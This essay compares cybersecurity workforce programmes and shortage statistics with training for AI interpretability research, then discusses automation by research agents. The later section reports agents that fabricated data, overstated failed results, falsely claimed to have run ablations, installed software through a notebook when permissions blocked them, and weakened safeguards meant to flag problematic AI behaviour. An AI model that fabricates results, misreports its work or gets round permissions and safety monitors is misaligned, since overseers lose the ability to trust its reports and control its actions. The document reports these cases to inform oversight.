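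NICE, the federal initiative behind the shared list of work roles, began in 2010. The Defense Department has its own, more detailed list, which grew from 76 to 79 roles in the year to November 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Such lists can help employers recognise people who already have the skills, though they don't train anyone. CSET suggests that part of the shortage comes from job advertisements that demand particular degrees or certificates and so exclude capable applicants.

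Apprentices avoid the problem CyberCorps graduates had, because they already have an employer. During a campaign from July to November 2022, American employers hired about 7,000 cybersecurity apprentices, most of them in the armed forces. That is more people than CyberCorps had graduated in over 20 years, though the apprentices' training varied and some were already in the military.

Britain's CyberFirst scheme, which began in 2016, gave undergraduates £4,000 a year and paid summer training or work. It also ran free courses and contests for school pupils. Like the Americans, the British later widened their funding beyond security. In 2025 the government announced TechFirst, a £187 million successor that also covers AI and other technology.

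### Hacking contests and paid flaw reports

Many security workers learned outside these programmes, for example in "capture the flag" contests. The organisers plant flaws in practice software and hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind each one. A contestant who breaks in can read the flag and submit it for a computer to check. The hacker conference DEF CON has held such a contest since 1996, and Carnegie Mellon University started a free online one for school pupils in 2013. At an NSF-sponsored aviation workshop, students competed to deal with a simulated attack on a major airport, including its check-in and baggage systems.

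Beginners can practise on an ordinary laptop, where a mistake harms nobody. They learn at once whether they have succeeded, without an expert marking their work. Employers can test applicants in the same way. Mark Gorak, a Defense Department official, said in November 2026 that the department wanted to give applicants timed tests on the tasks of a specific job instead of relying on their education or experience.

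Companies also pay outsiders to find flaws in real products. The browser company Netscape started an early reward scheme in 1995, and websites that run such schemes for many companies began to appear in about 2012. The researcher sends the company steps for reproducing the flaw, so the company can test the claim without having to trust the researcher's credentials. These schemes also give beginners permission to test systems that would otherwise be illegal to attack.

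An accepted bug bounty report is good evidence of skill, but bounties rarely provide a steady income. When the Defense Department first tried a bounty program in 2016, more than 1,400 people registered and the department accepted 138 reports, so at least nine in ten participants found nothing that qualified. The program was a bargain for the department, which spent about $150,000. Half of that went to rewards, which averaged roughly $540 per accepted report, so most participants would have needed another job.

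### What ISC2's gap measured

ISC2's estimate of the shortage, the workforce gap, changed a great deal from year to year:

| Year | Workforce gap |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.9 million |
| 2019 | 4.1 million |
| 2020 | 3.1 million |
| 2021 | 2.7 million |
| 2022 | 3.4 million |
| 2023 | 4.0 million |
| 2024 | 4.8 million |
| 2025 | Not published |

The gap fell by a third in two years and then rose by about 75 percent in three. Training programmes don't grow or shrink nearly that fast, so most of the fall and rise must come from employers' plans and budgets or from ISC2's methods, which changed during the period.

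ISC2 calculates the gap by estimating how many security workers organisations need, based largely on survey responses, and subtracting the number already working. ISC2 (2024) describes the number it subtracts as the people "available for hire", but it uses the active workforce of 5.5 million. Trained people who are looking for work therefore don't reduce the gap until someone hires them.

Suppose a hospital has six security workers, says it needs ten, and can afford seven. Its gap is four, but it has only one vacancy. If five newly trained people apply, one gets the job, four stay unemployed, and the gap falls to three. If the hospital later dismisses two workers to save money, the gap rises to five, and six trained people are out of work.

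ISC2's American figures for 2024 show the same effect. The gap grew by about 21,000, to 504,000, because the workforce shrank by about 40,000. The number of workers that organisations said they needed, which is the workforce plus the gap, fell by about 1 percent. In Britain, a smaller workforce accounts for about 90 percent of the increase in the gap.

A bigger problem with the worldwide total is that it includes shortages in China and India, although ISC2's workforce total leaves both countries out. It is hard to know how many more workers a country needs without knowing how many it has. China and India account for 3.1 million of the 4.8 million shortage, and for 80 percent of the increase since 2023. Without them, the shortage would be about 1.6 million. ISC2's figure of 10.2 million workers needed worldwide is also inconsistent, since it includes the Chinese and Indian shortages but not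 the people already working there.

The result also depends on the definition of a shortage. A survey for the British government estimated in 2023 that the country was short of about 11,200 new security workers a year, while ISC2 put Britain's gap at 73,439. The government's figure compares the number of people entering the field each year with the number needed to keep up with its growth and replace those who leave. It had fallen from 14,100 the previous year, mainly because the sector was growing more slowly, so a falling shortage doesn't necessarily mean training has worked.

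People also often mistake the gap for a count of vacancies. CSET, for instance, says ISC2 estimated up to 700,000 unfilled American roles. But ISC2 says the gap doesn't measure openings, and its American figure for 2023 was 483,000.

The blog Venture in Security is suspicious of ISC2's numbers because ISC2 sells training and certificates, so it benefits if people believe the shortage is large. Its post *Trust no one* also quotes a critic who found that half of the respondents in 2023 had no final say over hiring. A security analyst may be right that the team needs three more people, but the employer still may not pay for them.

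ISC2 stopped reporting the workforce gap in 2025 to focus on skills. In that year's survey, 59 percent of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 percent in 2024, while the share who thought their team had about the right number of people rose from 30 to 34 percent. ISC2 (2025) argues that adding people without the right skills won't necessarily solve a team's problems. That is sensible, but ISC2 also sells courses and so benefits from a skills shortage.

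### Small budgets and few first jobs

In 2024, respondents to ISC2's survey named lack of budget as the main cause of staff shortages, ahead of lack of talent for the first time. Cuts had levelled off by 2025 but continued. In that year's survey, 24 percent of respondents reported layoffs in their organisation's security team, 36 percent reported budget cuts and 39 percent reported hiring freezes. A third said their organisation couldn't afford enough staff. The largest organisations were hit hardest, with 49 percent of respondents there reporting hiring freezes.

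When employers do hire, they often want experience. In 2024, 31 percent of respondents said their team had nobody at entry level, and 15 percent had nobody with one to three years' experience. Most hiring managers had open posts, but they focused on filling mid-level and advanced ones. In 2025, a quarter of respondents said skills shortages had left them without the time or resources to train staff. Similarly, AI safety employers turn down promising juniors because they have nobody to supervise them.

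More recent figures are mixed. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that senior-titled security roles across the G7 countries grew by 65 percent in a year, while junior ones grew by only 5.9 percent. In *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, Coker (2026) reports that US job postings fell to a four-year low in 2026, with leadership posts among the worst affected. The figures cover different sets of countries, so they don't contradict each other, but the American decline clearly isn't limited to junior roles.

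Employers told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that they generally liked their entry-level hires but struggled to find people with the right mix of technical knowledge, practical experience and communication skills. The Chamber's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness* also reports that 85 percent of security decision-makers think most students can't go straight from high school into a security job. This suggests that some training is necessary, though it is weak evidence about people with degrees.

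The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows that an employer can have both a shortage of workers and a queue of applicants. Gorak said it was short of 24,000 cyber workers, out of a workforce of about 240,000. Four months earlier, it had advertised a paid 12-month apprenticeship that required no professional experience. *Launch Your Cyber Career* (Department of War, 2026) reports more than 70,000 enquiries before applications opened. The official advertisement, *DoW Cyber Apprenticeship Program* (Department of Defense, 2026), was due to close on 17 July but closed on 13 July, after 11 days. *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department had received more than 15,000 applications by then.

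Some of those applicants will lack the aptitude or fail to get a security clearance. DefenseScoop notes that the department didn't say how many apprentices it would take, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate. But the department evidently has no trouble finding people who want to start. It lacks people who can already do the work, and it can turn beginners into skilled workers only as fast as its experienced staff can train them.

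None of this shows that training was useless, since the workforce grew from about 1.3 million in 2004 to 5.5 million in 2024 and all those people had to learn the work somehow. In 2025, 30 percent of respondents blamed their skills shortages on not finding people with the right skills, and 29 percent blamed a lack of money to hire enough people. Better training could help with the first problem but not the second. The record does contradict the idea that a large declared need guarantees jobs for the people trained to meet it.

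### Lessons for a research field

Anyone planning interpretability training should therefore ask employers how many posts they can fund, how long those posts have been open, and why they rejected applicants. Barnes's account of METR is better evidence of a shortage than ISC2's gap because Barnes said METR could raise the money to hire. A laboratory's statement that it would like to be twice as large is weak evidence on its own.

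Interpretability is more exposed than most of cybersecurity to the problem CyberCorps had in 2025. Security workers can look for jobs at hospitals, banks and shops, but CyberCorps graduates depended on one employer, the government, and interpretability trainees depend on a few companies and donors. A funder could agree on jobs with employers before training starts, or set aside a year's salary for graduates who find nothing, to reduce the risk to trainees when an employer changes its plans.

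A training programme's size matters much more in a small field. CyberCorps' 220 graduates a year barely changed the size of the American security workforce. An interpretability programme of the same size would produce almost twice as many people each year as the 122 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in 2025. That could transform the field if there were jobs for them, but otherwise most of the graduates could be left without work.

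Contests would carry over to interpretability fairly well. Organisers could use the same planted faults as an examination would, in small open models that many people can each study on a single computer. But if contestants could find the faults just by prompting the model, the contest would reward behavioural testing more than interpretability. A better task might be to predict how the model's answers will change when the organisers switch off a particular component. A computer could check the predictions, and contestants would have to understand something about how the model works internally to do well.

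Paying outsiders to report flaws would be harder to copy in interpretability. A software company can confirm a flaw by following the reporter's steps, and an AI company could do the same for a prompt that makes its model misbehave. But an explanation of why the model misbehaves takes much longer to check, and experts may disagree about it. Outsiders also can't study the internals of the most capable models unless the company gives them access.

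Cybersecurity also has routine work that beginners can usefully do while they gain experience. At Oregon State University, students spend a year providing security services to schools, local governments and nonprofits under professional supervision. An interpretability group could have students do similar work for organisations that use open models, such as checking whether a probe still works after the model has been retrained. But few organisations currently ask for this, and the students would need supervision from experienced researchers, who are already in short supply.

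## Will AI systems reduce the need for trained people?

Checking whether a probe still works after retraining would suit a student, or perhaps a research agent, an AI system that does research tasks, such as running experiments, with little human help. If agents can do most interpretability work, the number of people in the field matters less, and people who start training now may end up in a different job. But agents could make trained people more valuable, because someone has to choose the questions and judge the answers.

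### Labels for millions of features

Sparse autoencoders produce far more features than people could label. Labelling the 30 million that Anthropic found in one model would take about 1,250 years of full-time work at five minutes each. Researchers therefore use language models for most labelling. This hasn't replaced any jobs, since nobody would have paid people to do it.

Delphi, a labelling tool from the research group EleutherAI, works roughly like this:

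1. It runs the model on a large amount of text and saves passages in which the feature is active.
2. A language model receives some of these passages, with the active words marked, and writes a short description of what they share.
3. A second language model receives the description and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature.
4. Delphi compares the predictions with the feature's real activity and gives the description a score.

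Suppose half of 100 new passages activate the feature. If the second model picks out 45 of those 50 and rejects 40 of the other 50, the description scores 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score depends heavily on which passages are in the test. The description "text about animals" would score well for a feature that responds only to cats if the passages that don't activate it were all about tax law.

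*Automating interpretability with agents* describes a manual check of the automatic explanations for 50 features from Gemma 2, an open Google model, in which 38 percent of the explanations failed. Some were too broad, too narrow or wrong. Others described the text the model had just processed, when the feature related to what the model would write next. Because the sample was small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 50 percent.

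The same team built an agent that could test its own hypotheses, turn features up or down, and revise its explanations. The agent only matched Delphi's scores, and human experts with a full set of tools scored worse than both. The experts may have been worse at labelling. But the scoring may also favour descriptions that are easy for another language model to use, in which case we can't use it to judge whether the experts understood the features better.

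Other systems also choose which features to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one with two linked loops. In the first, an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to tell them apart. For example, if a feature is active in contracts, a formal letter with no legal content could help show whether the feature responds to legal content or only to formal language. In the second loop, an agent writes sets of prompts, maps which ones produce similar activity inside the model, and looks for features that separate the groups.

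Natural language autoencoders can also translate a model's activity directly into sentences. Similarly, an activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, reports that activation oracles have given interpretability agents no clear gain. Natural language autoencoders did better in Anthropic's own test. The translation is now automatic, but it doesn't reliably help an investigator.

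### Goodfire's agents

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, from 2025, is the most detailed account of agents running interpretability experiments. Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, access to a notebook, a document in which a researcher can run code a few lines at a time and see the results. This let Scribe load a large model once and fix a small mistake without reloading it.

In one trial, Goodfire gave Scribe the genetic model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described the same feature in a paper. The language model behind Scribe may have been trained on that paper, so the result is weaker evidence of research ability than a new discovery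 would be.

Scribe also changed the faces in an image model's pictures by adding the difference between the model's activations for smiles and for frowns. In another experiment, it located neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi. These experiments are similar to the exercises that Nanda recommends for a newcomer's first months.

Goodfire's researchers had to catch several kinds of error:

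- When a bug or a blocked download stopped an experiment, an agent sometimes made up data and plotted the trend it expected.
- Agents put a positive spin on failures. One called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", although F1, a common measure of a detector's accuracy, runs from 0 to 1. An agent might also highlight the one input in a hundred that worked.
- Agents mistook bugs for breakthroughs and accepted results such as 100 percent accuracy at face value.

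A programming agent can run tests and keep working until the program passes. Research has no such test, and Goodfire found that its agents struggled to judge when an experiment was finished or whether its result was right. A second agent acting as a critic helped. In one case, GPT-5 spotted an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

Goodfire doesn't report how often these errors happened. It expected many of them to disappear as models improved, and today's models are much better than the ones it used. But it called human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments. Researchers can't safely build on unchecked experiments, but Goodfire noted that these do less damage than unchecked software because researchers can set them aside and carry on with related work.

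### Checking an agent's results

Some of the checking can be automated too. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which examines the code and data of an interpretability study along with the paper. It checks whether the experiments form a coherent process, give the same results when rerun, and produce findings that extend to new cases. The system agreed with human judges more than 80 percent of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

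This suggests that people alone aren't a very reliable standard, but it doesn't mean they can leave the checking to agents. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same system, the speaker describes agents that claimed to have done an ablation study (switching off part of a model to see what changes) when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers automate some of the evaluation, but that they don't yet have tools for evaluating the evaluators.

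The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, also warns that models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. A reviewer therefore needs the code and the raw results as well as the agent's report.

Dishonest agents would be harder to deal with than careless ones. When permission settings stopped Goodfire's agents from installing software, the agents found they could install it through the notebook instead. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Neither case involved an agent hiding a fault in a model it was studying, but both are good reasons not to let an agent control the only record of a safety investigation.

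A critic from another company is less likely to share the investigator's blind spots. Researchers can also plant faults in some of the models and see whether the agent reports them. As with human auditors, finding planted faults doesn't guarantee finding natural ones.

People already see very little of what agents do. At Anthropic, automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

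### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it estimated how often its agents completed tasks without human intervention. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. EconoTimes notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

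Anthropic published a different kind of estimate in September. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90 percent. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured. To make the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level, according to IT之家. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated that work was.

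Outsiders have had trouble confirming how much AI systems speed up research. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

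These figures don't show how much interpretability work AI agents can do, because neither is specific to interpretability and averages hide large differences between tasks. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for running and serving models.

The tasks that laboratories can score may also be unusually easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September analysis. A programmer can usually check whether a program runs, but an interpretability researcher may have no quick way to check whether a plausible explanation of a model is true.

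If agents become good at interpretability, computing power could limit the field more than headcount does. Reuters reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. If 1 percent of them worked on interpretability, that would be 300 agents, compared with the 122 full-time equivalents McAleese counted across the field in 2025. Anthropic hasn't published the real share. In a sample week in July, it used about 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capability work.

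### Fewer juniors, or more people checking

Suppose five junior researchers run 20 experiments a month, and each experiment takes one person one week. Then agents take over running the experiments, but a person needs four hours to check each one. The 20 experiments now take 80 hours of human work a month, about half of one person's time. If the team wants only 20 experiments, it needs far fewer people. If it has 200 experiments worth running, it still needs five people, but they all have to be able to check the results.

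Interpretability has many open questions, so demand for experiments could grow a lot. But an extra experiment is less valuable if researchers are testing the wrong ideas, and better critics will reduce the time people spend checking. If each experiment took one hour to check, those 200 experiments would need little more than one person.

The evidence so far suggests that people still make most of the decisions. OpenAI (September 2026) found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction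 for people who knew more about the subject. This is consistent with expertise becoming more useful with agents, though experts may also bring tasks that are easier to hand over in large pieces.

This division of labour may not last. Anthropic has tested Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. It also reports that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. Students therefore can't plan on agents staying weak at any particular part of the job.

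In a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep its coding agents. Yet OpenAI's measure of its work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September 2026. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving from other areas, and the response to a security incident in July. A company can therefore rely heavily on agents and still want more people for safety work, at least after an incident.

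Junior researchers are the most exposed to automation, because running experiments is both their main job and how they learn to judge other people's experiments. If employers stop hiring them, they save money at first but later run short of people who can check an AI agent's work. No single employer has much reason to prevent this shortage, since the people it trains can leave for a competitor.

Agents might also reduce the time mentors need to train each junior. OpenAI's support teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. If agents answered trainees' technical questions too, mentors could spend their time on choosing problems and interpreting results. If this let each mentor in the earlier example take three trainees a year instead of two, and the same share became mentors, the long-run growth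 rate would rise from 25 to about 32 percent a year. But mentors could instead spend the time saved supervising more agents.

Either way, trainees need practice at finding mistakes in work they didn't do. A programme could give them ten reports written by AI agents, some with invented data or a missing control, and ask which conclusions they would accept. Trainees would still need to run some experiments by hand, because it is hard to notice that a result is too good if you don't know what normal results look like.

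### Junior posts in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has more routine work for AI to take over than interpretability research does. An agent could run the five database queries for a suspicious mail-forwarding rule and propose a grade, leaving an analyst to review the doubtful cases. Attackers and monitoring software determine how many alerts arrive, so a company that handles each one faster may need fewer analysts.

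The recent hiring figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. AI could explain why junior security roles grew so much more slowly than senior ones across the G7, but junior roles still grew. In the United States, the fall in postings also affected leadership posts badly, which we wouldn't expect if AI were mainly replacing beginners.

Tight budgets and a reluctance to hire beginners also showed up in ISC2's 2024 survey, before agents became this capable. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted it at different times.

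Nobody publishes a count of junior interpretability jobs. The closest available measure is the number of training places, which has grown at MATS while AI agents have improved. But these places cover all of AI safety, and their number depends on what donors will fund, so it may keep growing after employers no longer want to hire junior researchers.

### Comparing teams with and without juniors

A randomised trial could measure what a trained junior adds. Organisers would prepare a set of interpretability questions with known but unpublished answers, for instance by building models that compute things in ways the organisers have chosen. They would randomly assign each question to an experienced researcher with AI agents, to an experienced researcher with AI agents and a newly trained junior, or to AI agents alone. Every team would have the same computing budget and deadline.

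The main measure should be correct findings per hour of the experienced researcher's time, since that time is scarce. The organisers should also count false findings, because an agent that produces 50 confident explanations may get a few right by luck. If adding a junior raised the rate of correct findings, training more people would help immediately. If it lowered the rate at first but raised it after six months, juniors would still be worth training, but someone would have to fund those months. If agents alone did as well as either kind of team, the case for training many more people would be weak.

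The organisers would have to repeat the trial every few months as models improve, and include some questions about large models, where the answers are harder to establish. Tests of agents working alone already exist, such as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can do sparse autoencoder research. People designed that benchmark, ran its experiments and analysed the data, and used AI only to help with the writing.

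Laboratories could provide evidence sooner. Anthropic already rates how far hundreds of kinds of research task have been automated, so it could publish separate ratings for interpretability, along with the hours people spend checking agents' results and the number of junior staff it hires. If agents ran more experiments each quarter while people spent fewer hours checking them and the results remained reliable, the field would need fewer people to do the same amount of research.
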